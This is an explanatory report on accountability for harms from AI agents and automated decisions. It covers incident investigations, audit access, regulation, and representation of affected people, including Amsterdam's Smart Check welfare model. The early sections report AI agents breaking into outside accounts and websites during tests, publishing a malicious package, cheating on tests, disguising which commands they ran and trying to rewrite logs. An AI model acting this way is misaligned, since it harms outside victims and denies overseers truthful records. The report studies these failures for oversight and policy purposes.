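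A spot check by an outside auditor would probably have missed Anthropic's incidents. Only six of the 141,006 runs in the first review had harmed anyone. If an auditor had read n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one of the six would have been about

1 − (1 − n / 141,006)⁶

Reading 1,000 runs would have given a 4% chance of finding an incident, and an 80% chance would have required reading about 33,000. Sampling works much better for detecting a biased lender, because the bias slightly affects many decisions. When events are rare and serious, somebody has to search every record for warning signs, as Anthropic did. The search must also cover the right records, and the first search did not include the January test.

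### Sites that outsiders traced

OpenAI's agents also used accounts and websites outside Hugging Face. Forlini reports that they got into four accounts on four other services, and The Decoder adds that two of the accounts gave only read access. OpenAI did not name the services but said it would notify their owners, so the account holders depend on the services to tell them. One known victim was a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. The agents used the customer's application as a base for the attack, but Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

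Outside researchers have since found other sites. Satter and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, describe a German-language wiki that the agents turned into a message board for cheating on tests. OpenAI kept this incident secret while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, counted 18 previously undisclosed sites that the agents had used between May and July. Fortune (2026) reported on 12 sites and on activity at Vanderbilt University, where agents requested one news page tens of thousands of times. Their requests put a user's access key into a log that anyone could read. These counts probably overlap.

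These discoveries show that developers don't always hold the only evidence. The agents left their messages in public, so outsiders could find and match them. This was much less harmful than what happened at Hugging Face, though it may not have seemed so to the owner of a small wiki. But outsiders could not have traced the break-ins by Anthropic's agents in the same way, because the evidence was in private company systems and Anthropic's transcripts.

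### How far to trust a developer's records

In Parkersburg, a court had to force DuPont to open its files. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts without a court order, and Anthropic notified its victims three days after identifying them. It deserves credit for that, but the victims still had to rely on how the companies interpreted their own records, and Anthropic's interpretation changed.

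In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, and the models wrote in their reasoning that the systems they attacked were simulated. By September Anthropic had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package, behaved much the same when given clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes its models' reasoning as biased and their behaviour as reckless, and says it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their beliefs. A victim deciding whether to seek compensation might view a badly configured test differently from a model that persists despite signs that it is harming somebody.

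Agents can also falsify the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. In roughly 7% of them, agents made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The examples the reviewers saw were small tests that were easy to spot. Agents also tried to rewrite older logs, but the reviewers saw no successful change to the source of the transcripts. Still, this is a good reason to keep a copy where the agent can't write to it. Hugging Face's log was valuable partly because the victim kept it, so investigators could compare it with OpenAI's.

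### The access METR was given

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back when they asked for more complete data. They received the transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This is much better access than researchers who study hiring software have had. The three visitors found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those had joined the attack.

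OpenAI still limited the review in important ways. It set the period to investigate as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' activity in May. In a post about the review, Greenblatt (2026) lists other questions outside its scope, including how far the security breach went, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI had investigated properly. A victim would probably most want an independent investigator to establish how far the breach went. OpenAI could also redact information that was not public, although the reviewers said they had noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

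Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, METR took no payment for the work, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It still needed OpenAI's cooperation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced their decisions about editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who can enter only by invitation would face the same problem.

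METR's agreement with Anthropic over Anthropic's four incidents runs for eight weeks, with a possible extension, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such misbehaviour.

Two of METR's other reviews at Anthropic had very different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR had much greater access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at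 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions and say that redactions had taken place, but the public had to take more of this review on trust.

Outside evaluators can also be involved in the harm. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that Irregular built, and neither company noticed that the tests were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The institute reported this itself on 4 August.

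### Brussels, Washington and the duty to tell

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most powerful models since 2 August. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests to developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

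By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, though it said publicly only that it was assessing their replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the investigations could open in December or January, and that fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission also had to ask the developers whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU.

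Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. It exempts research, and both companies' models were being tested when they broke out. But it also requires developers of powerful models to assess and reduce the risks they pose, and people familiar with the Commission's plans say the incidents could count as a failure to do that during internal research. The exemption seems easier to defend for the OpenAI prototype that did most of the damage, which the company never intended to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and went on sale the same month. Developers need to study dangerous abilities before release, but that is a much weaker reason for an exemption once a test reaches somebody else's computers, and the victim's losses are the same whether or not the model was being tested.

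The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat.

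None of these checks gives a harmed organisation a right to be notified. METR reports to the developer and the public. The Commission can demand information and impose fines, but its investigation does not oblige it to tell a victim what it learns. The accord's auditors will work for the developers. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to regulators. OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That would help victims only if the law required that they receive the notice.

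A duty to report also has no effect until the company knows that something has happened, as The Next Web points out. A developer that keeps few logs, or never searches them, would have less to report than Anthropic did. US rules on reporting chemical hazards have the same weakness. A duty to notify victims therefore needs a duty to keep logs and search them regularly. A developer that runs fewer tests has fewer transcripts to search, so it matters less that, according to The Next Web, almost no other developer could search on Anthropic's scale.

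A deadline of a few days for notifying victims looks practical, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. Companies can reasonably object that early notices may be wrong, since Anthropic had to correct its first account within six weeks. But a victim can change its passwords and check its data without knowing why the model attacked, so the details could follow later.

### People affected by agents in ordinary use

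Agents can also affect outsiders when nobody is testing them and none has escaped. An agent that changes a booking may cancel another passenger's seat, and an agent that updates a company's records may overwrite a colleague's work. The person who gave the instruction can usually ask the agent what it did, but the passenger who lost the seat may not know that an agent was involved.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined what public documents disclose about such cases. They chose 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks, that described agents in some detail. They then recorded which features each one clearly explained:

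| Feature | Documents that clearly described it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| A record of the agent's actions | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A pause for approval before an important action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge an action and get a review | 1 |

Only one document described a clear route for challenges. It was about designing AI systems that people can contest, and did not describe a working agent. Another 28 documents mentioned some kind of route but gave too little detail to show how it would work.

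These figures don't show how many agent products lack such protections, because Shi and DiFranzo studied documents instead of products. A company may have a complaints procedure that its engineers never wrote about, and most of the documents were research papers, whose authors had little reason to describe one. One person did most of the coding, with no independent check. Comparing the rows is more informative than any single number, because the documents that recognised effects on other people rarely explained what those people could do about them.

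More detailed logs alone would not solve this, and they could expose private information about customers and employees. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each action a reference number and showing the affected person only the part of the record that concerns her, including who authorised the action, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. In the Hugging Face case, the name of an OpenAI server happened to serve as a crude reference. A passenger whose seat has disappeared would need the airline to send her a reference number.

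## Representatives for people who cannot see the hazard

A passenger who doesn't know that an AI agent cancelled her seat won't ask the airline for its records, but somebody else could ask on her behalf. Workers' representatives have had legal rights of this kind for decades, and patients advise the US government on new drugs. Amsterdam tried something similar with a welfare fraud model, but it overruled the representatives and later gave up the project.

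### What a safety representative can do

In Britain, a trade union that an employer recognises can appoint safety representatives from among the staff, normally people with at least two years' experience. Under *The Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977* (1977), they have these rights:

- They can inspect the workplace every three months, or sooner if conditions change substantially or the regulator publishes new information about a hazard there.
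- After a serious accident or a case of certain work-related diseases, they can inspect the area and talk to workers in private.
- They can copy the safety records that the law requires the employer to keep, and the employer must give them other safety information they need.
- The employer must consult them in good time about the safety effects of new technology.
- They get paid time off for this work and for training, and can go to a tribunal if the employer refuses.

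Representatives can investigate a potential hazard even if no worker has complained about it, so the arrangement is well suited to hidden harm. Suppose the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), announces that a solvent damages the liver. The workers feel fine and have no reason to complain, but their representative can inspect the room where they use it and ask for the air measurements. A union representative can also contact HSE about anything that could cause significant harm.

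The employer can withhold information about named individuals, and information whose disclosure would seriously damage the business for reasons unrelated to safety. The employer pays the representative's wages, but only the union can withdraw the appointment. A representative who is dismissed also loses the role, but the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes it automatically unfair to dismiss someone for doing a safety representative's job.

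Workplaces without a recognised union come under separate 1996 regulations, which HSE's *Consulting workers on health and safety* (2012) also covers. Employees there may elect representatives, who can raise concerns but have no legal right to inspect.

American law lets a miners' representative accompany federal inspectors around the mine and forbids the company to punish him for it. The representative can tell the inspector if a section is cutting less coal than usual that day, which lowers the dust reading. At union mines, safety committees also carry out their own inspections and follow the company's appeals against citations, according to *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013). The union's contract with the mining companies lets the committees shut down a dangerous section in extreme cases.

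### More reported injuries and fewer deaths

Morantz compared 2,635 underground coal mines between 1993 and 2010, of which 355 had a union for at least part of that time. She allowed for differences in size, age, productivity, location and mining method. She also suspected that miners without a union were less likely to report injuries, because they feared reprisals. She therefore looked at several measures, from injuries that are easy to leave unreported to deaths, which are almost impossible to hide:

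| Measure, per hour worked | Union mines compared with others |
|---|---|
| Non-traumatic injuries, such as repetitive strain | 35% more |
| All reported injuries | 15% more |
| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations | 24% fewer |
| Deaths | 65% fewer |

The 95% confidence interval is 14% to 32% for the drop in traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% for the drop in deaths, which were rare.

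Better reporting can make a safer mine look more dangerous. Suppose 100 miners are hurt at a mine without a union and half of them report it, while 80 are hurt at a similar union mine and 80% report it. The union mine has 20% fewer injuries but 28% more reports (64 instead of 50).

Differences in reporting probably explain part of why studies of the 1970s, when they found any link, mostly found more injuries at union mines. But Morantz doubts that reporting explains all of it, because when she applied an older study's method to her data, the results were much like her own. Unions may have become effective only later. The difference in traumatic injuries was 8% from 1993 to 1998, which could be due to chance, and more than 30% after that.

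The study can't prove that unions caused the difference. Union miners were older and perhaps better paid, and Morantz had no data on the workforce of each mine. Few mines changed their union status, and those that did were often going through some other upheaval. But most researchers think miners are more likely to unionise where the work is more dangerous. If so, she would have underestimated the benefit. The drop in traumatic injuries was concentrated in larger mines, where a union can more easily staff a safety committee and send someone with every inspector, and there was no clear drop in the smaller half of mines.

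A greater limitation here is that miners can notice an injury such as a broken arm without a representative. Morantz did not study black lung, so her results are only indirect evidence that representatives protect miners from dust. Her method is still useful for AI. If complaints double after a city appoints representatives for welfare applicants, the software may be no worse than before. To find out, somebody would have to use a measure of harm that doesn't depend on people coming forward, such as the share of investigations that find nothing wrong.

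### Patients on drug committees

Workers can see some of what goes on around them, but a patient taking a new drug can't tell from her own case whether it works. She depends on trials and on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that decides whether a company may sell the drug. During the AIDS epidemic, patients campaigned for a say in drug development, and the FDA began to take their knowledge seriously and set up a programme for patient representatives. At first, they had regular seats only on the committees for antiviral and cancer drugs, according to an early FDA description. Other committees could include a patient representative when they discussed a treatment for a serious or life-threatening disease.

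The programme now works like this:

1. The agency decides which diseases or devices it needs advice on.
2. Patients and caregivers apply. They need personal experience of the condition but no scientific background, according to the FDA.
3. Staff contact an applicant only if her experience matches the FDA's needs.
4. The agency trains the people it chooses and usually appoints them as special government employees, which gives them access to confidential information. They must also follow federal rules on conflicts of interest, which cover, for example, shares in a company that the committee's advice could affect.
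5. They sit on advisory committees beside scientists, or advise the staff who review a product.

Their work covers trial design, the outcomes trials measure, the balance of risks and benefits, and labelling. Patients can contribute to all of these. A statistician can estimate how many people a drug will make nauseous, but a patient knows better whether another three months of life would be worth the nausea.

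The influence of the FDA's patient representatives is harder to judge. The FDA says it learns about patients' needs and preferences from them, but that is the agency's own assessment. Each representative is one member of a committee whose advice the FDA can reject, so she may not be the reason a decision goes her way. The early AIDS campaigners are the clearest example of patients changing how the agency works, and they did it through public pressure before they had seats on its committees.

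### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and an investigation can delay money the applicant needs. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the caseworker's first check. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants.

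Smart Check gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 facts, such as assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. Staff could trace how each fact affected the score. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could have learned the investigators' prejudices, as Rotterdam's model could have.

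In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled, "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, lists the council's reasons. The council thought treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and objected to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also argued that searching everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

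The city removed age and some other variables and continued the project. Its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, among others, had approved it.

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The analysts also tested the caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

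To correct the model, the analysts gave less weight in the training data to non-Western applicants whose applications contained serious errors, and more weight to Western ones. The model was then equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing two large groups would not protect smaller groups within them, such as migrant women.

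In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at picking the right ones. It also now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city reported that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more convincing on performance because they had the data and describe the results in more detail.

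The city may well be right that the test could not determine whether the model was biased. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of honest applicants in one group and 14% in another, an analyst would need about 1,030 honest applicants from each group to detect that difference reliably, by the formula used earlier for the lender. The whole pilot had fewer than 1,600 people, and some groups were much smaller than others.

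In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that it had spent about €535,000.

### Was the council right?

The council had given its advice twenty months earlier, and following it would have saved much of the money. But neither the council nor the engineers could have known how the model would treat each group, since the bias changed direction between the first test and the pilot. Without the tests, the city would have had no measurements of its caseworkers' bias. When the journalists raised this with van der Vliet, she said the council had always called the existing system discriminatory. Amsterdam has gone back to that system and repeatedly postponed a report on its caseworkers' biases.

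The council's argument about proportionality did not depend on any of these results. Even with an unbiased model, 97 of every 100 applicants whose data was searched would have committed no fraud. Bias tests can't determine whether that is acceptable. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Auditors usually take a system's purpose as given, so affected people may be the only ones in the process who question it.

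The project manager, Paul de Koning, thought the council would never have approved Smart Check because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. They had some reason to fear one, since the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. De Koning had a point, because a group that rejects every version of a model gives its designers little to work with, but that is no reason to ignore the group's objection.

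A right of appeal may not satisfy people either. In a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in welfare AI.

The city says citizen participation played a "crucial role" in the model's development. That is true of the list of variables but not of the decision to run the pilot. The Participation Council was discontinued in 2024.

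### A proposal for decision subjects

Anna Lenhart wants the US government to copy the FDA's programme for AI. Her memo is the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026). A decision subject is someone about whom an AI system helps to make an important decision, for instance on a job, a housing voucher or bail. Lenhart proposes three steps:

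- The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, would try out representatives of decision subjects when agencies buy such systems.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would involve them in writing standards for AI.
- Congress would add a flexible version of the programme to new AI laws.

One of her arguments is that statistics can't determine which kind of fairness a system should have. Suppose a fraud model scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group A 100 applications contain serious errors, and in group B 50 do. The model flags half of the applications with errors and 10% of the rest:

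| Group | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Honest applicants who are flagged | Flagged applicants who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 90 | 10% | 64% |
| B | 25 | 95 | 10% | 79% |

The groups are equal by one measure, since an honest applicant in either has a 10% chance of being investigated. But people investigated in group B are more likely to be honest than those investigated in group A. To lower the share of honest people among those investigated in group B to 64%, the model could wrongly flag only 45 people there. Honest applicants in group A would then face about twice the risk of those in group B. Amsterdam's officials made a reasonable choice to share the burden of wrongful investigations equally between groups, but they would not be investigated themselves.

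Purchasing is a promising place to start because a buyer can refuse to buy, and the government is already working on how to test what it buys. In March 2026, GSA and NIST announced a partnership to develop evaluation methods for AI in federal operations (Washington Technology, *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools*, 2026). NIST says the methods will measure performance, security and functionality in "real-world user workflows". But the user of a benefits tool is the official, and a tool can suit the official's work well while harming applicants.

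The proposed purchasing rule would not affect a private bank or employer unless Congress extended it. Lenhart also warns of "participation washing", in which an organisation invites affected people for show and gives them no real influence.

### Who gets consulted

Developers seldom consult people who are affected by a system but don't use it. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI and asked each about one system. While 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% had involved such people. The figures for the general public were 28% and 4%. By contrast, 58% had involved typical users.

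The sample was small and came mostly from a paid survey site, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But respondents were no more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it, which suggests that most companies choose whom to consult for other reasons. Respondents mainly wanted to learn what users and customers needed, and only 11% said they wanted to give affected people a say. Companies that involved outsiders usually showed them a prototype, after managers had already settled what the system was for. In a follow-up interview, one developer described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

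The law does little to secure affected people a say in how AI is governed. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, reviewed American and European laws that provide for affected people to take part in governing AI and data. Most of these laws encourage consultation without requiring it, and the two knew of none that obliges a company or agency to follow the advice. None explicitly funds the people it expects to take part. The GDPR directs organisations to seek people's views when they assess risky uses of data, but official guidelines suggest a survey may be enough. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights may involve representatives of the people affected, but don't have to.

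### Choosing representatives and giving them power

Hardly any of these laws explain what it means to "represent" a group. American cities with citizens' boards that advise the police have interpreted it differently. San Francisco has a board for each police district, while Phoenix has one for each of twelve demographic groups. Either method can fail, because someone who lives in a district or belongs to a group may not share the views of others in it. An operator that chooses the representatives can pick people who are unlikely to object. The FDA chooses its own patient representatives, but it has less reason to do this because it doesn't sell the drugs. Elections are harder to organise for welfare applicants than for miners, who share an employer. At Upstart, the two advocacy groups had expertise and staff, but borrowers had not elected them.

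Representatives also need money and technical help. Kaminski and Malgieri point out that people a company hires temporarily for a consultation may find it hard to oppose that company. They suggest public funding and access to neutral experts. Public funding is less of a safeguard when a government runs the system, as in Amsterdam.

German law addresses the need for expertise more directly. Employees can elect a works council, which has legal rights to information and consultation. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an employer's use of AI hasn't had to prove that it needs an outside expert, because the law treats one as necessary. The employer pays for the expert, but the two sides still have to agree on the details.

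Representatives' powers differ even more than the ways of choosing them:

| Representative | What they can examine | What happens if they object |
|---|---|---|
| British safety representative | The workplace and the employer's safety records | The employer can carry on, but the representative can go to the regulator |
| Safety committee at a US union mine | The mine, alone or with a federal inspector | In extreme cases the committee can close a section |
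| FDA patient representative | Confidential information about the product | The FDA can approve it anyway |
| Amsterdam's Participation Council | What the city presented about the model | The city could carry on, and did |
| Seattle's surveillance working group | A city department's request for new surveillance technology | The elected City Council decides, and can refuse |
| German works council | The employer's plans for AI, with an expert's help | For tools that monitor staff, the employer needs the works council's consent or an arbitration ruling |

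Kaminski and Malgieri suggest that regulators could give affected people a veto over some uses of AI. A veto would prevent consultations that change nothing, but it could also let a well-funded group block a system that would help people with less influence. In Amsterdam, a veto would have stopped the tests as well as the model. Kaminski and Malgieri's milder alternative is to make the operator report every objection it overrides, with enough objections leading to closer inspection or a ban. Seattle's arrangement is also a good one, because the working group advises elected politicians, who can reject the technology and don't run it themselves.

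### People who do not know they belong

Miners who represent other miners know they belong to the group, and a patient representative has a diagnosis or cares for someone who has one. Many of the people whom the hospital risk score passed over had never heard of the care programme, so they could not have volunteered to represent others in their position.

An operator could instead choose a panel at random from everyone its system has scored. Kaminski and Malgieri discuss a similar idea from the legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe, who proposes choosing community members much as courts choose jurors. Random selection would reach people who don't know about the system, but a small panel can easily miss a small group. If the system harms 2% of the people it scores, the chance that a random panel of 15 includes none of them is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. Even a panel member whom the system had harmed might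 not know it.

A representative doesn't have to be one of the people harmed. A British safety representative can protect colleagues from liver disease without having it himself, because he can ask for the air measurements. The equivalent for an AI system would be the pooled records of its decisions, or an independent analysis of them. Without either, a panel of rejected applicants would know little more about the system than each of them knew alone.

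The representative also needs the right to act for people who have not asked for help. The GDPR lets non-profit groups complain on behalf of people who authorise them, which is no use to someone who doesn't know that a system has scored her. EU countries may also let such groups complain without anyone's authorisation, but the GDPR doesn't require them to.
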